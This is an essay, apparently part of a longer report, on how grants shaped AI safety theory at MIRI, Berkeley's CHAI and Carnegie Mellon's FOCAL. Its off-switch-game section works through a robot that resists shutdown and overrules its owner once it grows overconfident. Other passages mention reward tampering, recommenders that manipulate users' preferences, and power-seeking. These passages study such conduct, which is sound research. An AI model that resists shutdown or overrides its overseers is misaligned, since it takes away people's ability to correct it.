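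The outside reviewer of this paper called it an important milestone. In a report published in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The reviewer added that universities could train a few more each year, but mostly put those resources into "other, more fashionable topics". This is one expert's estimate about one paper, but it describes a shortage of trained people more than of methods. The reviewer's main complaint was that nobody had yet tried the technique on a real self-updating program. Kumar was already leading a follow-up project with money from the Future of Life Institute, but it was going slowly because HOL itself needed work.

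The other published papers received worse reviews. One gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that the probabilities respect the logical relations between them. In 2016, an outside reviewer, a professor who worked on decision-making with limited computing power, objected that the method's running time grows double-exponentially, and could not see why a real decision maker should want its particular guarantees. The professor disliked MIRI's approach despite being "quite enthusiastic about the general space".

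Another paper was about a forecaster who predicts the results of increasingly long computations, so the answers take longer and longer to arrive. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another reviewer estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the argument out correctly, and found gaps in the proof. MIRI later published clarifications.

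### What MIRI predicted, and how it replied

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts before the reviews began. He published them with his reply in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), and warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviews | What happened |
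|---|---|---|
| Self-reference in HOL | Good 10%, so-so 65%, bad 25% | An important milestone, exceptionally well written |
| Unpublished draft on approximate prediction | Good 25%, so-so 35%, bad 40% | Very mixed reviews |
| Probabilities that respect logic | Good 20%, so-so 60%, bad 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
| Forecasting with growing delays | Good 8%, so-so 57%, bad 35% | Easy results, and gaps in the proof |

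Soares was right about the general tone, but he gave the most successful paper only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect. He gave at least a 40% chance of a good review to a game theory paper that was not among the five. That paper was about whether players who must predict one another can all start with beliefs that allow for what the others actually do.

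MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that, without much more time for discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If so, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence of failure. But someone doing poor research could correctly make the same prediction, so the prediction's accuracy is not evidence of progress either, and MIRI still needed a result that outsiders valued.

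In his reply, Soares agreed with many of the criticisms. He did not find the papers on logic and on delays compelling by themselves. He was interested in the clash between the obvious method for respecting logical relations and the obvious method for learning statistical patterns, which meant that a good theory would need something new. He said MIRI deliberately looked for questions that established methods did not suit, in the hope that some deep problems merely lay outside the usual areas of research. He wrote that a nonprofit made sense for such problems because they are "often an awkward fit for academia". A low score from academics therefore resulted partly from how MIRI chose its work.

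Soares thought his real disagreement with the advisors was that he was more pessimistic than they were about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people build first.

The advisors doubted that the agenda was useful, however hard its proofs were. They generally did not think that solving its problems would be crucial for safety, and they strongly agreed that doing so was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, the leading AI systems use deep learning, which strengthens this objection regardless of what academics thought of MIRI's papers.

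Open Philanthropy still felt it could defend any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It settled on $500,000, which best reflected its attitude and was similar to what it expected to offer strong academic groups. Its staff were unsure of their own technical verdict, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic of the advisors. They credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values years before most others, and they wanted to compensate its staff for the time the review had taken. MIRI's work was also less likely than most to attract ordinary research funding, so academics' lack of interest in it was a reason to give.

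### Logical induction and the larger grants

Logical induction, which uses a market in mathematical statements, resolved the clash that had interested Soares. Each share in this market pays one dollar if its statement is true. One of the 2016 reviewers used the example that the 10^100th digit of π is 7. Nobody can check this statement, but it seems to deserve a probability of about one in ten.

Suppose the market price of "this digit is 7" is 30 cents for one remote digit after another. A trader who keeps selling collects 30 cents each time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents. The total gain from exploiting this statistical pattern grows without limit as the slow computations finish. A trader can also exploit a logical relation. If the prices for a digit's ten possible values keep adding up to $1.20, a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20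 and pays out exactly one dollar, whatever the digit is.

Because logical induction rules out unlimited profits of either kind, its prices must eventually respect both the patterns and the logic.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a highly regarded machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom at least one close advisor rated as outstanding. Nobody comparable had been so enthusiastic about MIRI's research before. Open Philanthropy said that the review alone would not normally justify such a grant, and that its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. But it now had more reason to think that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, and worried less that a large one would look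 like an endorsement.

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 amount. Open Philanthropy intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

In February 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, a figure that includes money added that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) explains that its staff saw the arguments for and against funding MIRI much as before. Open Philanthropy based the amount on the combined judgements of a committee that advised on effective altruism grants. It gave another $7,703,750 in 2020, bringing its four general grants to MIRI to about $14.6 million.

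Despite its doubts, the funder gave money to MIRI. But the grants were for general support, and MIRI had added a machine learning agenda in 2016, so the total does not show how much went to agent foundations. The grants also do not show whether professors would have worked on these problems if paid to, because MIRI was not part of a university.

### Dewey's argument

Open Philanthropy had promised in 2016 to explain its technical reasoning in more detail. Dewey provided much of that explanation in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* in the summer of 2017, a few months before the larger grant. He spoke only for himself and warned that colleagues and MIRI staff disagreed with parts of it.

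Dewey began with the best version of MIRI's case he could construct. Advanced AI will have an enormous impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they should work out such an account first. Dewey accepted much of this, including most of MIRI's complaints about existing theories such as AIXI, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would give designers the understanding they need.

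He put the chance that it would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest example. Two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, but nobody seemed to have used it for any of those purposes. He also suspected that practical approximations would lose the properties that made the axioms attractive.

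Few AI researchers supported agent foundations, which lowered his estimate further. He gave a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe AI, assuming little other safety research took place.

Dewey then dropped that assumption. He was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This brought his final estimate down to around 10%. He reached that figure by judgement, since multiplying 20% by the remaining 25% would give 5%. He said that his respect for MIRI's researchers, who were far more optimistic than he was, kept him from going very low.

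In the comments on the essay, Soares called Dewey's summary decent but disputed its emphasis on unforeseen failures. He compared the mistakes he worried about to a small decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He thought basic theory helps with many failures at once. He said AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and cited Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of theory that had proved useful.

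Another commenter suspected that training AI on human reasoning looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano, its main proponent, answered that his proposal was concrete enough to criticise easily, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same difficulties.

A 10% chance of being very useful is not low for research on a possible catastrophe, and Dewey was "excited to support at least some" of this work. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence and give other researchers a chance to become interested, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

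### Is a lack of academic supporters evidence of low promise?

Of Dewey's steps, this one matters most for university research. The more often academics overlook good work, the less a lack of supporters should count against a research programme. Suppose a funder starts by giving a programme a 30% chance of being promising. If a promising programme would fail to attract supporters 30% of the time and an unpromising one 90% of the time, then seeing no supporters lowers the estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.63), or 12.5%. If a promising programme would instead fail to attract supporters 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.63), or about 28%.

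Dewey gave reasons to think that academics would have noticed. The 2016 reviewers had described MIRI's papers accurately and praised one of them, which suggests they were not dismissing MIRI as an outsider. He knew the technical advisors well, trusted that their opinions came from technical judgement, and said their assessment was probably the biggest single piece of evidence. Other topics MIRI had promoted, such as giving AI the right values and keeping it correctable, had found supporters at CHAI despite MIRI's odd style and lack of academic standing.

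The comparison with CHAI is Dewey's best evidence, because the same organisation had promoted both sets of topics. But the topics that succeeded also suited existing machine learning methods, and CHAI had Open Philanthropy's money. Their success shows that academics will adopt an outsider's problem when they have the tools and funding for it. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a promising problem if they had neither.

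Dewey also gave a counterexample. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers supported it, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He relied mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied the work seriously, and he knew of no similar testimony for the rest of the agenda. A few months later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy cited such testimony from one expert about logical induction. One favourable expert does not outweigh four advisors who remained sceptical on balance, but the testimony weakened Dewey's contrast between decision theory and the rest of the agenda.

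Commenters challenged the inference on two grounds. One, who had spent four years in machine learning, thought Dewey could conclude little from the field's silence because most researchers had never heard of the problems. Another observed that all four technical advisors came from machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted similarly critical advisors when it funded OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked. A third replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved away from it. The second commenter then listed several people on MIRI's research forum who could have advised, including Demski and Vadim Kosoy.

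Academics may avoid a topic because nobody funds it, while funders avoid it because academics do. Dewey's reasoning could reinforce this cycle because he counted academic indifference twice. It lowered his estimate of how likely the research was to be useful. It also lowered the value he expected from a grant even if the research was useful, because he wanted grants to draw more AI researchers into safety, and an unpopular topic draws fewer.

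But he also counted indifference as a reason to fund the work, since a grant matters more when few others would pay for it. Open Philanthropy had used the same reasoning in 2016 and went on to increase its support, so others' indifference did not shut MIRI out of funding. It is harder to tell whether it shut out university researchers. The reviewer's remark about fashionable topics and Soares's remark about the awkward fit with academia both make this plausible. But showing that funding was the obstacle would take a case of a professor who wanted to work on logical uncertainty and gave up for lack of money, and neither remark describes one.

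### From 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas. It said these made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It also said that it had made the decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, that it had stretched its attention too thin, and that leaving an area was not a judgement on the value of the work. Good Ventures did not mention agent foundations in the announcement.

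The claim that most agent foundations work fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He made it in a personal capacity in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2025), an essay he first posted in December 2024. Todd listed kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding, including MIRI, which he placed under the rationality community, a movement concerned with clear thinking from which MIRI draws many of its supporters. In a separate list of work that Open Philanthropy was not funding, or not fully funding, he included organisations below its bar "for whatever reason (e.g. most agent foundations work)".

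Todd had just served as a recommender for SFF, so he had some knowledge of which groups needed money. But he gave no source for the remark and no reason for the decision, and he added that Open Philanthropy might be wrong. His two lists also describe different events, since MIRI could lose Good Ventures' support because of the community it belonged to, while another group could fail Open Philanthropy's ordinary test of value for money. By then MIRI had closed its agent foundations work anyway. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, by a grantmaker who gave PIBBSS $25,000, reports a similar trend away from the subject among large safety funders, also without details.

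Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, warned that a decision not to fund someone doesn't reveal the reason, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. His colleagues often thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, and they had helped some of the groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding find money elsewhere. He was discussing grants for reducing catastrophic risks generally, and neither confirmed nor denied what Todd had said about agent foundations.

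Good Ventures has since reopened some of the areas it had closed. In October 2025 it was again willing to consider work on whether digital minds matter morally, along with a few other subjects case by case. Agent foundations was not among those named. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes a major change of direction at Open Philanthropy as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since put more effort into advising other donors, whose preferences may differ.

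Its present opinion of agent foundations can therefore only be inferred. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* stars its favourite topics and warns of a high bar for others. It opens with attempts to make large language models misbehave, which are very different from axioms for an ideal reasoner. That fits Dewey's stated preference in 2017 for research close to existing AI systems.

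## What did grants support at Berkeley?

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Stuart Russell, a computer science professor and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the center. He had been publishing on related questions since the 1990s, so CHAI is a good case for checking whether a large grant opened up new problems or expanded a professor's existing interests.

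### The 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy committed $5,555,550 over five years and listed topics that the centre "may focus on". One was inverse reinforcement learning from sources such as text and video. This method looks for a reward function, or rule for scoring outcomes, that would explain someone's actions. Another topic was goals that contain partly undefined terms, such as "health" and "death". The list also included the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and cannot work everything out, and conceptual questions such as how to trade off different people's interests and whether values stay stable over time.

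All of these topics concern giving an agent good goals, which MIRI's 2014 agenda treated separately from highly reliable agent design. The list did not include logical uncertainty, decision theory or reasoning about successors, though the word "may" meant Russell could add them.

Open Philanthropy's reasons had more to do with people and institutions than with particular research problems. Its staff had been studying how donors build academic fields and had the impression that successful donors very often funded new centres. They expected a centre to help researchers learn about AI safety and spend more time on it, and they hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning. They also wanted to back Russell because they knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks that worried them.

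Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had committed most of this money or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the outcome of a slow and very competitive process.

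Open Philanthropy believed that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. If that was right, CHAI probably would not have existed in 2016 without the grant. Russell would probably have worked on AI safety anyway, since he already had grants and students for it.

The staff also forecast a 50% chance that, in two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the staff's technical advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The forecast did not include any research results. The grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, so CHAI would probably need other donors to spend $2 million.

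### Later grants

Open Philanthropy kept supporting CHAI, partly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launching CHAI |
| 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers at BERI, and other support for CHAI |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
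| 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | More research and student training |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 over two years, as first announced | Stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns |

The November 2019 grant, listed in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, was a small supplement. The 2021 renewal was much larger, averaging $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate. Open Philanthropy said the renewal was meant to expand research and student training related to the risks of advanced AI, but named no specific topics.

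By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given CHAI over $17.1 million, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little over $120,000. The three grants to Berkeley in the table total $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the renewal in April 2024, which probably explains the difference.

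Grants made through BERI paid for things that are awkward to buy through a university. Open Philanthropy's $705,000 grant to BERI, which Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* dates to 2019, included a year of support for machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired. Open Philanthropy assigned this grant to Daniel Dewey, who had explained his doubts about MIRI's approach two years earlier. A later Open Philanthropy grant paid for interns' stipends, software and computing. Engineers and computing power help with experiments more than with proofs, so the BERI money probably did more for CHAI's machine learning than for its theory.

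### What Russell was doing before 2016

Russell had long been interested in how a machine with limited computing power should reason. In 1995 he and Devika Subramanian published a theory of bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the same environments. A chess program that searched every line of play could in principle choose perfect moves, but it would run out of time before making its first. The bounded-optimal program gets the best results possible on the given computer within the time limit. This is close to what MIRI wanted from a theory of reasoning, and Russell was working on it two decades before CHAI opened.

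He was also an early advocate of inverse reinforcement learning, the first topic on Open Philanthropy's list. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. In spring 2016, before the grant, he and the roboticist Anca Dragan taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI. One student, Jaime Fisac, went on to work on the problems CHAI studied and became a professor at Princeton.

The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, CHAI's best-known idea, was also in print when the centre opened, so it cannot be a result of the CHAI grant. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), FLI's announcement of 31 August, describes the paper as published that month. Russell told FLI that his group's work, "funded previously by FLI", was already producing surprising ideas.

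The proposal for safe AI by Russell and his students may still owe something to philanthropy. FLI funded Russell in its 2015 round, after he had developed the basic method but before he and his students turned it into the proposal. The grant could have paid for the time that step took, although Russell's earlier work on the method suggests that he would have been interested anyway. Outside Berkeley, Fern and colleagues had already studied much the same setting under another name.

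### Assistance games

Researchers at CHAI now usually call the setting of the 2016 paper an assistance game. An assistance game corrects a flaw in using inverse reinforcement learning to build a helpful robot. A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning might watch its owner make coffee every morning, infer that coffee is valuable, and try to get some for itself. In an assistance game, the robot instead tries to get the owner what the owner wants.

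The person and the robot share a reward that depends on preferences only the person knows. The robot assigns an initial probability to each set of preferences it considers possible, then updates these as it watches the person. The person has a reason to teach, since a robot that understands the reward will help more. The person might therefore make coffee slowly and with exaggerated movements, which would waste effort if the robot weren't watching.

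Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, contrasted this approach with what he called the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume it is correct. CHAI's researchers extended the approach with inverse reward design, in which the robot treats its programmed reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted. This evidence is poor for situations unlike those the designer had in mind, so the robot becomes cautious in them. They also showed that a robot can learn what people want from the state of the world before it has seen anyone act. For example, if a fragile vase stands unbroken in a busy room, people have probably been taking care to walk around it.

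Russell wrote that CHAI sent most of its work to the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, because he wanted the mainstream to adopt the new model. That choice favoured questions that their reviewers could judge.

### The off-switch game

In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Russell credited earlier work by Soares and colleagues at MIRI with defining the underlying problem, an AI system that resists shutdown and repair. The first version of the paper appeared on 24 November 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. CHAI was then about three months old, so the paper probably drew more on the group's existing methods than on anything the new centre had set up.

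Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

- If it acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the action and lets the owner decide, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A rational owner who knows her own preferences will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad.

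The robot does best by leaving the decision to its owner. It defers without being programmed to obey, because it has the same goal as its owner and believes she knows more about the decision than it does.

But people make mistakes. Suppose the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Letting her decide is then worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 40%. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that would otherwise act defers only if the owner's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad.

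In reply, CHAI's researchers accepted that perfect obedience is not the best policy. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues argued that the best-performing robot sometimes overrules a person. Russell pointed out that designers of partly self-driving cars already limit the driver's control. He also concluded that the economic pressure for efficient AI systems will tend to produce some that ignore their users' instructions.

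Another objection is that the robot becomes less willing to defer as it learns, because its willingness depends on its uncertainty and each observation of its owner reduces that uncertainty. The table continues the example for a robot that sees a series of actions by its owner, each four times as likely if the proposed action is good as if it is bad.

| Observations so far | Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect owner | Value of deferring to an owner who errs 10% of the time |
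|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| One | 86% | 7.1 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Two | 96% | 9.2 | 9.6 | 8.6 |

After two observations, the robot would act rather than consult an owner who errs 10% of the time. Even with a perfect owner, it would gain only 0.4 by asking, so a small penalty for delay could be enough to make it act without asking. Once a robot has learned everything it can from its owner's behaviour, it has no further reason to keep the switch available to her.

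If the robot has interpreted its owner's behaviour correctly, its confidence is justified and she benefits on average. But suppose it has mistaken a habit for a preference, and the true probability is still 60%. The robot expects 9.2 from acting and 8.6 from deferring, but acting is actually worth 2 on average and deferring is worth 5. So it overrules its owner in the kind of case where she most needs the switch.

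Russell conceded this point. He wrote that a machine with a mistaken prior (the probabilities it starts with) could wrongly conclude that it knew human preferences perfectly, and could then resist shutdown. He still thought the paper had taken "a bite out of" the problem, because critics could now say which of its assumptions failed. One possible remedy is a very broad prior that never rules out what people really want. Russell listed as open questions whether a machine could compute with such a prior and whether the gain in safety would make the machine less useful. A broad prior would also not help a robot that misreads people's behaviour, a problem CHAI's researchers studied separately.

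MIRI had wanted an agent that accepts correction even when its designers have made a mistake. The off-switch game guarantees deference only if the designers have got the prior and the model of human behaviour roughly right, which is much less than MIRI wanted. But it also turned a vague worry into a small calculation that a doctoral student could extend. Berkeley's researchers could formulate the problem this way because they already had the assistance game.

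### Critch and the questions he brought from MIRI

Andrew Critch's research is the clearest example of work on a MIRI question moving to CHAI. When he left MIRI for CHAI, he brought an unfinished result about programs that read each other's code.

The result concerns FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. The original version may search for a proof forever. A bounded version checks only proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none. When two bounded FairBots play each other, Löb's theorem alone no longer guarantees cooperation, because the proof that both cooperate might be longer than k symbols.

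Critch showed that a single proof covers every sufficiently large value of k, the limit on the search. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number into the proof, and a number in the millions has only seven digits. The proof's length therefore grows far more slowly than k. Once k is high enough, the proof fits within the limit, so both programs find it and cooperate. Levine's open problem about the length of such proofs amounts to finding how high the limit has to be.

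According to Russell, MIRI's researchers had conjectured the result but struggled to state it rigorously enough for peer review. Critch worked out the formal version at MIRI and took it through peer review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. FLI had already listed a version under its grant to MIRI's Benja Fallenstein. Philanthropists therefore funded the work at both MIRI and CHAI, and the main idea came before CHAI was involved. CHAI gave Critch a university post where he could finish the work and colleagues who could build on it.

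At CHAI, Critch also worked on bargaining over what a shared AI system should do. This work started from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if a group makes choices rationally and never goes against a preference that all its members share, it must act as though it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem assumes that the members agree on how likely different events are. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, Desai, Critch and Russell dropped this assumption for a machine that makes a series of decisions.

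Suppose two companies share a machine and start with equal weight in its decisions. One thinks there is an 80% chance that demand for their product will rise, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. In the best contract, the weights change according to how well each forecast did. If demand rises, they go from 1:1 to 0.8:0.2, or 4:1 in favour of the first company. If it falls, they become 1:4. Before they know the outcome, both companies prefer this to a contract that keeps the weights equal, because each trusts its own forecast and expects to come out ahead.

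Critch wanted to make it easier for rival groups to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. This work overlapped with Open Philanthropy's 2016 list of topics, which included trade-offs between people, but his work on program games did not. CHAI's core support let him pursue both, whereas he might have had trouble justifying the program games work under a project grant for the listed topics.

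Other people at the centre took up these interests. CHAI's publication list, *Research*, includes a 2022 paper by Critch, Russell and Michael Dennis, then a doctoral student, on surprises in games between programs. It also includes work on games among identical players by Critch and Russell with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who later worked on related questions at Carnegie Mellon.

Joseph Halpern of Cornell, one of CHAI's original investigators, had reached a similar question independently of MIRI and without proofs about source code. He and Rafael Pass studied "translucent" players, whose intentions may leak to their opponents. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. If a player who decides to defect has a probability q of giving this away, and the opponent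 then defects too, defecting yields 5 − 4q on average. Cooperation is better when q is above one half.

Work at CHAI connected the two approaches. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) describes a visit by Tom Lenaerts, a computer scientist from Brussels, who worked with Dennis on how translucent players relate to commitment devices. A centre is well suited to enabling such collaborations, but a single one is weak evidence that the centre changed what academics as a whole could solve.

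### How the topics changed after 2020

In September 2020, Russell wrote that a complete theory of beneficial AI needed a better account of embedded agency. A machine that is part of the world it acts on might interfere with its own sensors to create false rewards, or change its own workings to become easier for people to understand and trust. Russell hoped to collaborate with MIRI on the subject.

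Russell also wanted to extend bounded optimality to assistance games. He described a "gaping hole at the center of AI research", which was that nobody had a solid theory of why an agent should know things, reason and plan when it could simply learn what to do after each possible history. This question is as fundamental as anything on MIRI's list, but Russell came to it through his own earlier work.

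Most of the areas that expanded were outside agent foundations. Russell counted 54 papers by CHAI's researchers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Many were about learning preferences from human feedback, imitating human behaviour, or learning from recorded data. One listed paper introduced a test of language models' general knowledge that became a standard benchmark. In a more theoretical paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, a result that supports the worry that AI systems will seek power.

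Recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, became another major interest. Jonathan Stray joined CHAI in 2021 to work on them. In a 2022 paper, Micah Carroll, Russell and others studied how such a system can raise its score by changing what its users want, and how designers might estimate and penalise this. Open Philanthropy had listed the long-term stability of values as a conceptual question in 2016, and recommender systems gave CHAI's researchers an example that millions of people used every day.

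*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) groups the next year's publications under assistance games, recommender systems, attacks on deep learning systems, cooperation between agents, and the effects of AI on society, with no heading for embedded agency. In the year's most striking result, CHAI's researchers and their collaborators beat AI systems that play the board game Go better than any human, using an odd strategy that no human player would fall for. In October 2022, CHAI also held its first workshop with government funding, from the National Science Foundation, where 51 people worked on a research agenda for provably safe AI.

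Individual students continued to work on theory closer to agent foundations. Nisan Stiennon gave a talk on games and imprecise probabilities, and Johannes Treutlein wrote about cooperation between distant agents who reason in similar ways. Neither subject was one of the centre's main themes, and the most likely explanation for both is the students' own interests.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have asked for the change in topics, since it named none in the 2021 renewal. The arrival of large language models is a more likely cause. Russell wrote that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a turning point and gave CHAI an opportunity to pay more attention to regulation. The new staff and CHAI's choice of conferences probably also contributed.

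More recent work has taken a more experimental approach to some of the old questions. CHAI has published a benchmark for machines that must learn when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert, which is the central choice in the off-switch game. In another project, Tu Trinh and colleagues found that letting an agent ask for help when it is uncertain mostly reduces the harm from learning the wrong goal, although their methods had substantial weaknesses. CHAI has also studied flattery by language models and what it would mean for AI to be politically neutral.

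Research on assistance games has spread to other universities, largely through people who trained at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, where the Algorithmic Alignment Group lists *Open-Universe Assistance Games* among its 2025 papers. Russell believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person to get a faculty job at a major university after giving a job talk focused on the risk of misaligned AI. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student who had been working on programming languages, switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in 2017. He later went to Google DeepMind. Shah's switch to AI safety is better evidence of the centre's influence than Hadfield-Menell's research, because Hadfield-Menell was already working on assistance games when the grant arrived.

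The 2021 grant's five-year term ended in 2026, and Open Philanthropy's page about it mentions no successor grant. CHAI's *Our Research* describes the centre as a laboratory for rebuilding AI on "provably beneficial principles". It is too early to tell whether the centre's theoretical work will shrink without the grant, and that may depend more on where its former students find jobs than on what happens at Berkeley.

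## What did grants support at Carnegie Mellon?

The main philanthropically funded project at Carnegie Mellon University is the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). Its director, Vincent Conitzer, is a computer scientist who specialises in game theory and has also published in philosophy journals. The lab studies how AI agents should deal with one another when they can read, copy or predict each other. This is much closer to MIRI's decision theory than most of CHAI's research is, so FOCAL is a good place to look for a MIRI topic that became university research because of grants.

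In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) illustrated the lab's concerns with two Amazon sellers whose software set the price of a book about flies. One program kept charging slightly less than the other, which kept charging about 1.27 times as much as the first. Under such rules, a $35 price passes $20 million within 60 rounds. The real price reached $24 million before anyone stopped it. Conitzer's point was that AI systems that each serve their own user well may not produce a good result when they interact.

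### The founding money

Two gifts supported Conitzer's work at the new lab when he moved from Duke University in 2022. The Center for Emerging Risk Research in Basel gave $3 million and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gave $500,000, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. CAIF's *Announcements* confirms both sums and describes the smaller one as the foundation's first major grant.

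The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists its grant as running from 2021 to 2025. It wanted the lab to develop the decision theory and game theory that advanced AI agents would need to cooperate, and to learn how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. It also expected workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme. The Center for Emerging Risk Research said only that AI would play a growing role in society and that cooperative intelligence should be an important part of it. Neither donor named a particular problem, so the gifts were close to core support. However, CAIF named decision theory, which Open Philanthropy had not listed among its topics for CHAI.

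The Center for Emerging Risk Research had also provided CAIF's founding money, so almost all of the $3.5 million came from one foundation. The two gifts are therefore not evidence that separate funders had reached the same opinion of Conitzer's research.

In papers from 2023 and 2024, the lab's members also credited CAIF, Polaris Ventures (the Basel foundation's new name), and Jaan Tallinn's donor-advised fund, an account at the charity Founders Pledge from which he recommends gifts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* credits lab member Caspar Oesterheld's doctoral fellowship from the Future of Life Institute. The acknowledgements give no amounts, so Tallinn's share is unknown. His support seems not to have come through SFF, whose list includes a different Carnegie Mellon laboratory.

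CAIF's original grant has ended, but the same donors were still supporting the lab in 2026. In April and August of that year, Conitzer and his students thanked CAIF, Tallinn's fund and Macroscopic Ventures, the latest name of the Basel foundation. The August paper was *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), by Emanuel Tewolde, Ratip Emin Berker, Conitzer and others. CAIF's doctoral fellowships also helped support Tewolde and Berker. The donors may have made new gifts, or the lab may have been spending what remained of the old ones, but in either case it still depended heavily on a few funders.

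### What Conitzer and Oesterheld brought with them

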